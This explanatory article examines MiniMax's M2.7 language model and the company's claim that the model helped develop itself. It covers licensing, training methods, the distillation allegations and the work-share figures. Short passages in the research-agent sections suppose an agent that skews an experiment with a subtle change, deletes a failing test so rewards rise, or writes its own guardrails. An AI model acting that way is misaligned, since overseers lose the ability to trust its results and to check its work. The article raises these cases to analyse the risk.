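# MiniMax M2.7 and the claim that it helped develop itself

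## What MiniMax released and what it claimed

MiniMax M2.7 is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text and code. The Shanghai company MiniMax released it on 18 March 2026 for software engineering and multi-step office work. In the launch post, *Early Echoes of Self-Evolution*, MiniMax (2026) called it "our first model deeply participating in its own evolution". The company said its engineers had given versions of the model some of the work of producing the final one.

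The news site VentureBeat reported the launch the same day and called this a move toward recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself and each improvement makes it better at making the next one. MiniMax's own term, self-evolution, is narrower. It means that a model improves the software around it and helps run the experiments that produce later versions.

### The company and its M2 models

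Computer-vision researchers from SenseTime, an older Chinese AI company, founded MiniMax in December 2021. One of them, Yan Junjie, is its chief executive. The company's consumer products include Talkie, an app for chatting with invented characters, and Hailuo, which generates video. MiniMax listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. It is small next to the American laboratories whose models it compares with its own. It had 415 employees in 2025 and revenue of about $79 million.

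The M2 line began on 27 October 2025, according to both Caixin Global's *MiniMax Unveils M2 Model to Compete on Speed and Cost* (2025) and the programmer Simon Willison's *MiniMax M2 & Agent*. Caixin Global reported MiniMax's pitch that the best foreign models were too expensive and too slow for mass use in agents (models that work through a task in steps, using tools), while the cheaper Chinese ones were often not good enough. M2.1 came next. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7*, a page of data on how the models run on different chips, dates M2.5 to 12 February 2026 and M2.7 to 18 March, 34 days later. M2.7 kept the architecture of M2.5. MiniMax's flagship is now M4, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

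### How M2.7 became available, and on what terms

On launch day, nobody outside MiniMax could obtain a copy of M2.7. The company offered it through its own product, MiniMax Agent, and through a paid API, which lets other people's programs send text to the model on MiniMax's servers and receive replies. VentureBeat saw this as a change for a company known for open releases. By its count, Chinese start-ups had kept two leading models closed in recent months, first GLM-5 Turbo from z.ai and then M2.7.

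The closed period lasted 24 days. NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.7* (2026) gives 11 April as the date the model's weights appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Weights are the numbers inside a model that are set during training and stay fixed when the model is in use. Anyone who has them can run the model without going through its maker. M2.7 has about 229 billion weights, most of which take up one byte each, so the download is roughly 229 gigabytes, far too much for an ordinary computer. NVIDIA lists four of its H100 data-centre processors as its test hardware. In May MiniMax published a technical report on the whole line, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

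The weights came with restrictions. Ryan Lee, who leads developer relations at MiniMax, told users on Hugging Face that his colleagues had disagreed about whether to publish them and that he had pushed for it. MiniMax first released M2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. It later switched M2 to a "modified MIT" licence, a label it also used for M2.5 and, at first, for M2.7. Lee conceded that using the label for M2.7 was "a poor choice of framing" and changed the description.

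The actual text bears the title Non-Commercial License, and in it MiniMax (2026) sets these terms:

- Individuals may use the model free of charge, including on their own machines to write code and build applications.
- Non-profit organisations, universities and researchers may use it free for non-commercial research and teaching.
- Any commercial use requires MiniMax's written permission in advance, and the user must then display the words "Built with MiniMax M2.7".
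- Nobody may use it for military purposes, or for several other listed ends such as spreading harmful falsehoods.

Commercial use means any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". MiniMax's examples are a paid service that relies on the model, commercial use of an API that serves it, and deployment of a modified copy for any commercial purpose. A company therefore has to ask before selling something built on the downloaded weights. Lee says that whether it also has to pay depends on the case.

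A harder question, and the first one raised in the Hugging Face discussion, was whether someone who downloads the model and uses it to program a commercial application needs permission. The version of the licence that users were quoting then had no list of free uses. MiniMax later added one that expressly covers personal "development of applications". But the same document still bans commercial use, so it is unclear whether a freelancer writing a client's program at home needs permission.

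MiniMax said it added the restriction to protect its reputation, because other companies had hosted its earlier models badly, compressing them too far or setting them up wrongly, and people who tried those versions blamed MiniMax. Several users replied that MiniMax could solve that problem by controlling its trademark and leave the software free. NVIDIA's page still describes M2.7 as ready for commercial use and its licence as modified MIT. Lee has withdrawn the "modified MIT" label, and the licence text, not NVIDIA's description, applies to anyone who downloads the weights from MiniMax.

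M2.7 is thus an open-weight model but not an open-source one in the usual sense, since open-source licences do not exclude commercial use. MiniMax used the terms loosely. Its launch post ranked M2.7 first "among open-source models" on a test of office work, though outsiders could not yet download the model. On the MiniMax page that accompanies the weights, the same sentence uses "open-weight" instead.

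VentureBeat reported that M2.7 cost $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, the same as M2.5. A token is a fragment of text, and 1,000 tokens make up about 750 English words. In October 2026 MiniMax's *Pay as You Go* price list still showed those prices, and listed a faster variant, M2.7-highspeed, at twice the price. Subscriptions at launch ranged from $10 a month for 1,500 requests every five hours to $150 a month for heavy use of the fast variant.

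### Terms: one bug, from report to repair

MiniMax's claims about M2.7 rely on a few technical terms, which a small bug fix can introduce. Suppose an online shop's program crashes whenever a customer places an order on 29 February.

Given the customer's complaint and the faulty file, a *language model* produces text one token at a time, and that text may well contain a correct repair. But the model cannot open the file itself or run the shop's program to check whether the crash is gone. The repair also does not change the model's weights, so if the same complaint arrives the next day, it starts again from nothing.

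An *agent* is a model that works in steps, calling tools such as a terminal or a browser and reading the results. The shop's agent might search the code for everything that handles dates, place a test order dated 29 February, read the error message, edit a line and place the order again. If the crash persists, it tries something else.

The model only produces text, so another program, the *harness*, has to carry out these steps. MiniMax also calls it a scaffold. When the model writes a request to run a test, the harness runs it and adds the output to what the model reads next. The harness also supplies the model's standing instructions, its tools and any notes it keeps from earlier sessions (its memory), and controls when the work continues or stops. A poor harness can make a good model less effective. For example, if the model keeps making the same useless edit, a harness that checks for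 repetition can interrupt it, while one without the check will let it continue until time runs out.

A *skill* is a stored set of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for one kind of task. The shop's programmers could write one for date errors, with instructions to reproduce the crash, repair it, and then search the other files for the same mistake. Each skill in one of MiniMax's own tests exceeded 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words.

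A *trajectory* is the full record of a job, including the agent's reasoning, its actions and everything it read in reply. Developers can use trajectories to see where an agent went wrong and improve it. Customers pay for the tokens in them. SemiAnalysis cites a MiniMax figure that M2.5 used an average of 3.52 million tokens per task on a widely used set of bug repairs, with a running time of 22.8 minutes. If nearly all of those tokens are input, a repair costs about a dollar at list price, and less when the server can reuse text it has already processed.

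*The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes checking bug repairs with two kinds of test. A fail-to-pass test fails on the faulty program and must succeed on the repaired one. In the shop example, this is the order placed on 29 February. A pass-to-pass test must succeed both before and after the repair, as orders on every other day should. This second kind catches an agent that fixes the crash by breaking something else. MiniMax uses such tests in reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to make behaviour that earned a higher reward more likely, with the reward here coming from passing the tests.

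A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. SWE-Bench Verified, for example, consists of several hundred real bugs and measures the share that an agent repairs. A benchmark score depends on both the model and its harness. MiniMax reported three SWE-Bench Verified scores for the same M2.5 weights: 80.2% in the Claude Code harness, 79.7% in Droid and 76.1% in OpenCode.

There are two ways to improve the shop's agent. One is to train the model further, which changes the weights and takes a lot of computing. The other is to leave the weights alone and rewrite the harness, including the skills and memory. This is ordinary programming and writing, so a model good at both might do it for itself.

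### The four claims

MiniMax's summary of M2.7's part in its own development runs to a few sentences. During development, the company wrote, it let the model update its own memory and build dozens of skills to help with reinforcement learning experiments, and then let it improve its learning process and its harness in the light of the results. The details are spread over the rest of the launch post, and they amount to four separate claims:

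1. An internal version of M2.7 built the research harness, the program in which MiniMax's researchers work with an agent to plan, launch and debug their experiments.
2. In the daily work of the company's reinforcement learning team, M2.7 can handle 30% to 50% of the workflow.
3. M2.7 revised the harness of a coding agent over more than 100 rounds without human help, and performance on MiniMax's internal tests rose by 30%.
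4. Entered in 22 machine-learning competitions, M2.7 improved its own entries from round to round over 24 hours and reached medal standard in 66.6% of them, averaged over three attempts.

MiniMax did not repeat all of these claims in every document. The page that accompanies the weights includes the 100 rounds and the competitions but not the 30% to 50% figure. In the abstract of the technical report, MiniMax describes "an early step toward *self-evolution*" and names two activities, debugging training runs and modifying the model's own scaffold. MiniMax was bolder in the launch post, where it wrote that the process "initiates a cycle of model self-evolution" and that it expects such work to move gradually towards full autonomy, with no human involved in preparing data, training models or evaluating them.

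Some press coverage claimed more than MiniMax had. VentureBeat wrote that M2.7 had handled between 30 and 50 percent of "its own development workflow". MiniMax's sentence comes at the end of a description of how one team runs its experiments, and the company gave no figure for how much of its overall development M2.7 had carried out.

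## How M2.7's weights were trained

MiniMax trained M2.7 in the usual two phases. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in text that runs to trillions of tokens. Post-training then teaches it to carry out tasks, first through imitation of good examples and then through reinforcement learning. M2.7 could help only with work that remained once a usable version of it existed, so the dates of these stages matter as well as their content. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* contains most of what MiniMax has made public about these stages.

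### A mixture of experts

M2.7 is a mixture of experts, a model divided into many parts, only a few of which run at a time. It therefore uses only 9.8 billion of its 229.9 billion weights, about 4%, on each token.

The model passes each token through 62 layers. In each layer, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the word "it" can take on the meaning of an earlier noun. A feed-forward step then processes each token separately. M2.7 has 256 small networks for this step in each layer, called experts, whereas the older design sends every token through one large network. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, so different tokens may go to different experts. The layer then combines the eight outputs. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, and training sets the router's weights along with the rest of the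 model's.

This design reduces arithmetic but not memory use. The experts contain nearly all of the model's weights, and the router may pick any of them, so the whole model has to be loaded even though most of it is unused at any moment.

MiniMax tested many small experts on a model with 17.8 billion weights, 2 billion of them active. With 32 experts and two active per token, the model scored 19.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. With 128 experts, each a quarter of the size, and eight active, it scored 24.1 using the same amount of computation per token. The score on short programming tasks rose from 29.7 to 32.5, while the score on general knowledge barely changed. Smaller experts allow far more combinations, with about 1.4 trillion ways to pick eight experts from 128, compared with 496 ways to pick two from 32.

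MiniMax also tried to reduce the computation needed for attention, but abandoned the attempt. Full attention compares each token with all earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Limiting some layers to a window of recent tokens takes less. MiniMax trained several variants that did this and found that short tests did not reveal how their performance had suffered. One variant matched full attention on MATH and on general knowledge, but when tested on finding the most common words in a 128,000-token text, it scored 72, while full attention scored 90. An agent's trajectory can reach 192,000 tokens, so MiniMax kept full attention in every layer.

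### Pre-training

Pre-training used 29.2 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers, books, code and question-and-answer texts, with a larger share of code, mathematics and science than in the raw material. The main phase covered the first 19.9 trillion tokens. During the other 9.3 trillion, MiniMax mixed in better data and lengthened the texts in steps from 8,000 tokens to 192,000, using long PDF documents and code files joined end to end. Other models scored the documents for quality.

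MiniMax describes only one pre-training run for the series. It made M2.1 by giving the M2 generation further post-training (MiniMax, 2026), and M2.7 has the same architecture as M2. M2.7 therefore most likely started from the pre-trained weights that MiniMax had before it released M2 in October 2025, and M2.7 cannot have contributed to those weights.

### Turning pull requests into tasks

Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a computer can mark automatically. MiniMax makes many of its coding tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Its raw material is the pull request, a proposed change to a project that often comes with a description and tests. Suppose a programmer had repaired the online shop's 29 February crash in this way. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* sets out six stages that would turn the repair into a training task:

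1. A program collects pull requests from public projects with permissive licences and applies fixed rules. It keeps those that the project's maintainers accepted and that have relevant tests.
2. An agent builds an environment in which the shop's code can run, using Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs. The agent writes a build script, runs it, reads the errors and revises the script. MiniMax says this is harder outside Python, because languages such as Java, Rust and C++ need particular compilers and build tools.
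3. The pipeline labels the pull request as a bug fix, a new feature, a speed improvement or some other kind of change.
4. The label determines the reward. For a bug fix, the pipeline extracts the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests and confirms that the programmer's own repair passes them. For a new feature it relies on the tests that came with the feature, and for a speed improvement on tests that show a stable difference in performance.
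5. A model compares the description with the tests and fills in what is missing. If the description said only that the checkout was broken, an agent would have too little to go on.
6. The pipeline makes variants. It can plant further bugs, merge neighbouring changes into a longer job, or reverse the task, so that the agent has to write the fail-to-pass test itself.

The result covers more than ten programming languages. People designed the stages, but agents build the environments. Engineers would otherwise do this slow work by hand for each project.

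A second pipeline, Terminal-Gym, relies more on agents and starts from questions on the programmers' site Stack Overflow. An agent writes both the environment and the test, and revises them until the test runs properly or the agent reaches a retry limit. The pipeline then removes hints from the instructions and favours the versions that models fail more often. If the agent misunderstands the question, it can build the same mistake into the environment and the test. The first pipeline avoids this weakness because each pull request comes with a human fix to check against.

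Tasks that involve building a whole application have no ready-made tests, and people contribute more to them. Engineers write task templates, grading standards, and instructions that correct the model's known bad habits, such as overusing gradient backgrounds on web pages. A verifier agent then opens each application, clicks through it, and rejects it if it does not run. Before training, MiniMax removes parts of the engineers' instructions so that the model learns to follow them without being given them.

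MiniMax does not name the model behind any of these agents. Earlier M2 models may well have built environments that M2.7 later trained in, but the company does not claim this.

### Teacher models and Anthropic's allegation

For office work, which includes web research, business documents, spreadsheets and slides, MiniMax relied on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, these outputs come from "a rotating set of strong teacher models". MiniMax ran the teachers in varied harnesses so that the student would not depend on one arrangement of tools, and it filtered the results. For spreadsheets, a separate program recalculates the formulas and compares the cells with a known answer. For slides, MiniMax preferred teachers whose work looked good.

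MiniMax does not name the teachers. They could be its own earlier models, other companies' open-weight models or closed commercial ones. Three months before the technical report appeared, the American company Anthropic accused MiniMax of distilling its Claude models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, and it says the companies got round this through resellers. It says MiniMax's requests focused on coding by agents and on the use and coordination of tools. It also says that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its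 traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified MiniMax with high confidence from request metadata and signs in the infrastructure, and that the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with MiniMax, and in the same post it uses the accusation to argue for export controls on chips. It objects to the false accounts, broken terms of service and copying by competitors, but calls distillation itself "a widely used and legitimate training method". Lichtenberg (2026), an editor at *Fortune*, placed the dispute in a longer debate over what separates fraud from normal industry practice.

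TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three companies had responded, and MiniMax does not appear to have answered publicly since. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies, including MiniMax. CyberScoop reported that the agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

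China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*, says the ministry's spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones. The ministry had already made both arguments in defence of Moonshot AI. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points out in its summary of that earlier statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, that the ministry denied the distillation while calling the practice widespread in China and the US.

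Anthropic did not name the MiniMax model. It wrote that it had observed the campaign through to the model's launch, so the launch must have come before 23 February. That suggests M2.5 or an earlier model, since M2.7 came out on 18 March. If M2.5 did learn from Claude, some of what it learned may have carried over to M2.7 through shared data or weights. The phrase about teacher models does not show whether Claude was one of them, because other models could also be strong teachers. In either case, M2.7 learned part of its office work by copying other models, and its role in its own development does not explain that part.

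### Forge, the reinforcement learning system

MiniMax first trains the model to reproduce the trajectories that pass its checks, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The model then attempts tasks itself in reinforcement learning. MiniMax built a system for this called Forge and described it in *Forge*, a post about training M2.5.

Forge consists of an agent side, middleware and a training side. The agent side runs the harness, the tools and the shop's code. When the harness needs the model's next step, it sends the text so far to a gateway in the middleware, which forwards it to the training side. There, a rollout engine runs the current model and returns its answer, which might be a command to search for code that handles dates. The agent side carries out the command, and the cycle repeats. Meanwhile, the middleware stores the records in a data pool. A train engine on the training side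 takes finished trajectories from this pool, calculates how the weights should change and sends the new weights to the rollout engine.

A harness only has to send its requests to the gateway, so MiniMax can train the model inside harnesses whose internal workings are hidden from Forge. The company has connected hundreds of types of harness. Training in many of them is meant to make the model's performance depend less on which one it runs in.

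Some trajectories finish in seconds and others take hours, so Forge needs a rule for the order in which it uses them. Under strict first-in-first-out, one slow trajectory can delay all those behind it. If the train engine takes whatever finishes first, the early updates come mostly from short, easy tasks and the hard ones arrive together later, which makes training unstable.

Windowed first-in-first-out is a compromise that lets a few quick jobs overtake a slow one but stops the easy tasks at the back of the queue from crowding out the hard ones at the front. If ten trajectories, numbered 0 to 9, are in progress and the window covers three of them, matching MiniMax's example of 30%, the train engine may use 0, 1 and 2 in any order. If 1, 2 and 7 finish early, it takes 1 and 2 at once but has to leave 7 and wait for 0, a long job. After it uses 0, the window moves to 3, 4 and 5. Number 7 becomes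 available only when the window reaches 5, 6 and 7.

Forge also avoids repeated work. An agent's twentieth request usually contains the text of the nineteen before it, and Forge processes this shared text only once. MiniMax reports that this makes training up to 40 times faster without changing the result.

### CISPO: from rewards to new weights

The train engine uses a formula called CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization, where IS stands for importance sampling). MiniMax introduced it in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a paper on an earlier model, to solve a problem with older methods.

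Generating trajectories takes a lot of compute, so MiniMax updates the weights several times from the same batch (16 times for M1). After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that produced the batch. The usual correction multiplies each token's influence by a ratio, its probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Very large ratios can make training unstable, so PPO and GRPO, two widely used methods, ignore a token from a successful attempt once its ratio exceeds a limit.

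MiniMax found that this removed the wrong tokens. Words such as "Wait", "However" and "Recheck" are rare, but they often mark the point where a line of reasoning changes direction. Because they start with a low probability, a modest increase gives them a high ratio, and the older methods then stopped learning from them. CISPO limits the ratio and keeps the token. Training raises the value of this objective:

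$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\mathrm{sg}(c_{i,t})\,A_{i,t}\,\log p_{i,t}(\theta)\right]$$

$$c_{i,t}=\min\left(\frac{p_{i,t}(\theta)}{p_{i,t}(\theta_{\mathrm{old}})},\;1+\epsilon\right)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\theta$ stands for the current weights and $\theta_{\mathrm{old}}$ for the weights that produced the batch.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks and over the attempts that the old weights produced.
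- $G$ is the number of attempts at a task. Attempt number $i$ has $T_i$ tokens, and $N$ is the number of tokens in all the attempts together.
- $p_{i,t}(\theta)$ is the probability that the current weights give to token number $t$ of attempt $i$, given the task and everything before that token.
- $p_{i,t}(\theta_{\mathrm{old}})$ is the probability that the old weights gave to the same token.
- $c_{i,t}$ is the ratio of these two probabilities after clipping, which replaces any value above $1+\epsilon$ with that ceiling.
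- $\mathrm{sg}$, for stop-gradient, tells the train engine to treat the clipped ratio as a fixed number when it works out how to change the weights.
- $A_{i,t}$, the advantage, is the reward the attempt earned from this point on, minus a baseline. It is positive if things went better than the baseline and negative if they went worse.

The reward mainly reflects success at the task. MiniMax adds smaller rewards for speed, which encourage parallel work, and penalties for faults such as mixing languages or writing a tool request in the wrong format.

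Suppose the shop's agent edits a file, then writes the token "Wait" and notices that the real fault is in another file. The repair succeeds, and the advantage is 1. The old weights gave "Wait" a probability of 0.01 and the current weights give it 0.05, so the ratio is 5. Suppose also that the ceiling is 2.

CISPO cuts the ratio from 5 to 2. This token then adds 2 × 1 × log 0.05, or −5.99, to the objective, before division by the total number of tokens. If the weights change so that "Wait" has a probability of 0.06, the term rises to −5.63. Training therefore still makes the word more likely, but only two-fifths as strongly as it would without clipping. PPO, with a typical limit of 1.2, gives the token a value of 1.2 at either probability, so the model learns nothing from it.

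MiniMax also sets a lower limit of 0 on the ratio, but this has no effect because a ratio of two probabilities cannot be negative. A token whose probability has fallen from 0.2 to 0.02 counts a tenth as much as one whose probability is unchanged.

*MiniMax-M1* acknowledges that clipping makes the calculated change in the weights slightly biased. For the paper, MiniMax compared CISPO with DAPO, a rival method that raises PPO's upper limit, by training another company's model, Qwen2.5-32B, on mathematics problems. CISPO reached the same score as DAPO on a 2024 competition in half as many training steps. This supports using CISPO for mathematics, but MiniMax has not published a similar comparison for the long agent trajectories on which it trained the M2 series.

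### Where M2.7 took part

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives M2.7 a role in one of these steps, the running of reinforcement learning experiments:

| Step | Who or what did the work | M2.7's stated part |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and pre-training | MiniMax's researchers, with models scoring the documents | None |
| Coding tasks | People designed the pipelines; unnamed agents built the environments and some of the tests | None |
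| Office trajectories | Unnamed teacher models | None |
| CISPO and Forge | MiniMax's researchers, who had both in use by the time of M2.5 | None |
| Reinforcement learning experiments | Researchers plan them and make the main decisions | Reads logs, finds faults, changes code and settings |

Even in that last step, the train engine calculates M2.7's new weights from rewards, and M2.7 can affect them only by changing the code and settings of a run.

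MiniMax gives two explanations for the improvement from M2 to M2.7. In the introduction to its technical report, it attributes the gains on agent benchmarks partly to self-evolution. In the discussion of results, it says that the size of the gains follows its investment in data, and that they were largest where it had added new kinds of task. For example, it credits new training data for the rise from 26.6 for M2.5 to 39.8 for M2.7 on a test of writing a whole code project from a description. The report doesn't compare training with and without M2.7's help, so readers can't tell from its figures how much each contributed.

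## The research agent and its share of the workflow

MiniMax's researchers use M2.7 in their reinforcement learning experiments through a setup that *The MiniMax-M2 Series* calls the Model Iteration System. It consists of a research agent, which is M2.7 running in its own harness, and a routine that divides each experiment between the agent and the researchers. MiniMax describes this division as "humans steer while models build".

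An experiment of this kind involves changing one thing about training, such as the size of a reward, then training a model for a while to see whether it improves. Having the idea is a small part of the work. Someone also has to find out what others have tried, prepare the data, start the run, notice when something breaks and fix it. MiniMax wrote in the launch post that this work could previously take several researchers from different teams.

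### One experiment, from idea to decision

Suppose a researcher thinks that the training penalty for badly formatted tool requests is too small and wants to double it. The experiment is invented, but the steps follow MiniMax's account of its reinforcement learning team's daily routine:

1. The researcher discusses the idea with the agent in a chat, and the agent helps to search the literature for earlier work on such penalties.
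2. A specification records what will change, what will stay the same and which measurement will decide the matter. The agent keeps track of it from then on.
3. The agent prepares the data and launches two training runs, one with the old penalty and one with the new.
4. The agent watches both runs. After some hours, the average reward in the second run drops sharply.
5. The drop prompts the agent to read the logs. It finds that the environments containing the online shop's code have become slow to start. Tests run out of time, so correct repairs earn no reward. The penalty is not the cause.
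6. The agent raises the time limit and files a merge request, a proposal to add the change to the team's shared code. It then runs a smoke test, a quick check that the program can start and finish a small job.
7. The researchers look at the results and decide whether to adopt the new penalty, drop it or test something else.

MiniMax calls this a dual-loop workflow. The agent repeats steps 4 to 6 by itself, while step 7 leads to a new experiment only when people decide on one. Between reviews the agent may continue with "bounded analysis", but MiniMax does not say what the bounds are. The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* describes a company diagram with five stages: planning, development, analysis, review and a return to the start. Colours distinguish the stages that run autonomously from those that need a person.

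The agent can affect the outcome most in step 6. If it raises the time limit in only one of the two runs, the comparison is unfair, and the new penalty may seem to help when the improvement came from the extra time. MiniMax credits the agent with finding "subtle yet key changes", and a reviewer can easily miss a subtle change. The company does not say whether a person has to approve each merge request.

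The Decoder points out that OpenAI had described using early versions of GPT-5.3 Codex for similar work: finding bugs during training, managing deployment and evaluating test results.

MiniMax does not say when the internal version of M2.7 built the harness, so it is unclear how much this system contributed to M2.7 itself. M2.7 came out little more than a month after M2.5, although work on it may have begun earlier. The launch post describes the harness as driving the cycle that produces "the next generation of models", so later models may have gained more from it than M2.7 did.

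### What the harness contains

MiniMax wanted an agent that could work with many research groups, each with its own tools and data. The harness therefore connects to data pipelines, training environments and the company's computing infrastructure. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, the harness gives the model skills, persistent memory, evaluation infrastructure and "safety guardrails".

The skills are hierarchical, so the agent can combine small ones into a larger one. A skill for diagnosing a failed run might use separate skills to find the right log, compare the run with an earlier one, and write a report. MiniMax tested how well M2.7 follows skills on MM Claw, its own test of everyday assistant work, and found that the model complied 97% of the time across 40 long skills. MiniMax has not published a figure for the research skills.

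Without persistent memory, the agent would have to diagnose the slow environments again the next time they caused trouble. The agent updates its own notes, so its mistakes can last too. If it had blamed the larger penalty for the drop in reward, it might advise against larger penalties in later experiments until someone corrected the note.

The evaluation infrastructure tests what the experiments produce. According to the launch post, the harness also collects feedback, builds test sets for internal tasks and uses the results to revise its own skills, memory and structure. MiniMax's main example of this is a run of more than 100 rounds on a coding harness.

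MiniMax does not describe the guardrails. They could be a limit on how much computing the agent may use, a block on deleting data, or a rule that a person must approve any change to the code that calculates rewards. The approval rule would be especially useful because the agent can edit code that affects how models train. If it tried to fix a run by deleting a test that kept failing, rewards would rise even though the model had not improved.

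### The statement that people wrote none of the code

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* says that an internal M2.7 model generated the agent's whole workspace "with zero human-written code". The launch post says only that the company asked an internal version of M2.7 to build the harness. Neither document includes the code, its length or a record of the sessions in which the model wrote it, so outsiders cannot check the paper's claim.

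It is plausible all the same. A harness is ordinary software, and MiniMax trained M2.7 to write software. But the statement is only about who wrote the code, and people still had at least four kinds of work to do:

- **Goals.** MiniMax's staff decided to build a research agent and chose what it should be for. Researchers still set its goals.
- **Specifications.** Someone had to tell the model what the harness should do. A person can settle much of a program's design without writing any code, for example by telling the model to file its notes by project and not by date.
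- **Review.** Researchers check the agent's output and decide what happens next. MiniMax does not say how many versions of the harness they sent back or what corrections they asked for.
- **Infrastructure.** The harness needs systems underneath it to train models. Forge, the computing clusters, the storage and the sandboxes (closed environments where agents can safely run code) are all separate from the harness.

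The infrastructure alone takes a lot of work. Yan Junjie, MiniMax's chief executive, said in December 2026 that the company had rebuilt almost 80% of it in a year, according to *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事* (2026), a report by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng.

MiniMax also says that no person wrote code for another, simpler harness, which it used in the machine-learning competitions. Yet in the launch post, MiniMax wrote that it "designed and implemented" that harness. Both statements can be true if the staff designed the harness and a model wrote the code. MiniMax may well mean the same thing in its statement about the research harness.

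Taken literally, it also means that M2.7 wrote its own guardrails, since MiniMax lists them as part of the harness. A mistake by the model could then weaken both its work and the checks on that work. Limits outside the harness, such as restricted permissions on the agent's accounts, would reduce this risk, but MiniMax does not mention any.

### What the 30% to 50% figure counts

MiniMax has published the figure in three wordings. The launch post said that M2.7 "is capable of handling 30%-50% of the workflow". A company statement from the same day, which appears in CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026), put it at about 30% to 50% of the workload "in certain research and development scenarios". Two months later, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* described M2.7 as "absorbing 30% to 50% of the daily iteration workload".

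"Absorbing" describes what the model does, not just what it could do, as "capable of handling" does. "Workload" refers to an amount of work rather than the series of steps in a workflow. "Certain scenarios" leaves open whether MiniMax picked the ones where the agent did best. Like VentureBeat, The Decoder dropped such limits when it wrote of "the entire workflow".

None of the three wordings comes with a unit or a method. MiniMax may have counted tasks, hours or steps, or asked its researchers for a rough impression. MiniMax also does not explain the range, which could reflect differences between days or researchers, or uncertainty. The researcher Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, treats the figure as the company's own estimate.

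The choice of unit can change the result a great deal. The table divides up an invented experiment that would take people 40 hours without an agent:

| Task | Hours of human work without the agent | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the experiment | 10 | People |
| Search the literature | 3 | Agent |
| Write the new training code | 12 | People |
| Prepare the data and launch the run | 3 | Agent |
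| Watch the run and read the logs | 4 | Agent |
| Repair a fault | 2 | Agent |
| Interpret the results | 4 | People |
| Decide what to do next | 2 | People |

The agent does four of the eight tasks, or 50%. Those tasks used to take 12 of the 40 hours, or 30%. If MiniMax counted individual actions, such as opening a file or running a command, the agent's share could exceed 90%, because an agent may take hundreds of small steps to read the logs of one run. All three figures would correctly describe the same experiment.

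An agent can also do work that nobody did before. Suppose a team that used to spend 100 hours a week on experiments now spends 90, while the agent checks every log around the clock, which would take a person 60 hours. The agent now does 60 of the 150 hours of work, or 40%, which is in the middle of MiniMax's range, but the team has saved only 10% of its time.

### What a proper measurement would need

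To measure how much work the agent saves, MiniMax would have to compare experiments done with and without it. It could take the next 40 experiments its reinforcement learning team plans, randomly assign half to the agent, and record how long people spend on each. Without random assignment, researchers would tend to give the agent the experiments that suit it.

The count would have to include the time people spend instructing the agent, checking its changes and undoing its mistakes. An agent that saves four hours of debugging but needs three hours of checking saves only one hour overall. MiniMax would also need to record how long each experiment took and whether its conclusion held up when someone repeated it, since a fast experiment with a wrong result can waste more time than it saves. Such a trial would be demanding, because half the experiments would have to go without a tool that the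 company believes in. A less demanding study could sample finished experiments and have researchers outside the team judge from the records how long the agent's part would have taken a person. The result would depend on their judgement, but readers would at least know what the percentage meant.

For M4, MiniMax published a share with a clear unit, computing. 凤凰网科技 reports that the company said early versions of M4 worked on data, reinforcement learning, infrastructure and the monitoring of training. MiniMax said that using these models to improve themselves and their successors took about 15% of all computing in post-training research and development.

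The 30–50% figure measures human work and the 15% figure measures computing, so the lower number does not mean that the models' role shrank. Reading a log takes little computing but may save a researcher an hour. A training run takes a lot of computing whether a person or an agent starts it. The report also does not specify whether the 15% includes the training runs the models launched or only the computing they used for their own work.

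### How much faster the work could go

Even if M2.7 does remove 30% to 50% of the human work, the team can work at most 1.43 to 2 times as fast. This assumes that an experiment consists entirely of human work, done without gaps, and that the agent's own work takes no time and needs no checking. Removing 30% of the human work then leaves 70% of the time, so the team works 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast. Removing 50% makes it twice as fast.

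Training runs also involve waiting for computers, and an agent that takes over human work does not shorten that. With waiting included, the speed-up is:

$$S=\frac{1}{w+(1-w)(1-f)}$$

Here $S$ is the old elapsed time divided by the new one, $w$ is the share of the old time spent waiting for computation, and $f$ is the share of the human work that the agent removes.

Suppose an experiment takes ten days, five of human work and five of waiting. If the agent removes half the human work, the experiment takes 7.5 days, which is 1.33 times as fast. A researcher who runs one experiment after another could finish 33 in a year of 250 working days, up from 25. If checking the agent's work adds half a day to each experiment, the total is eight days and the speed-up falls to 1.25 times.

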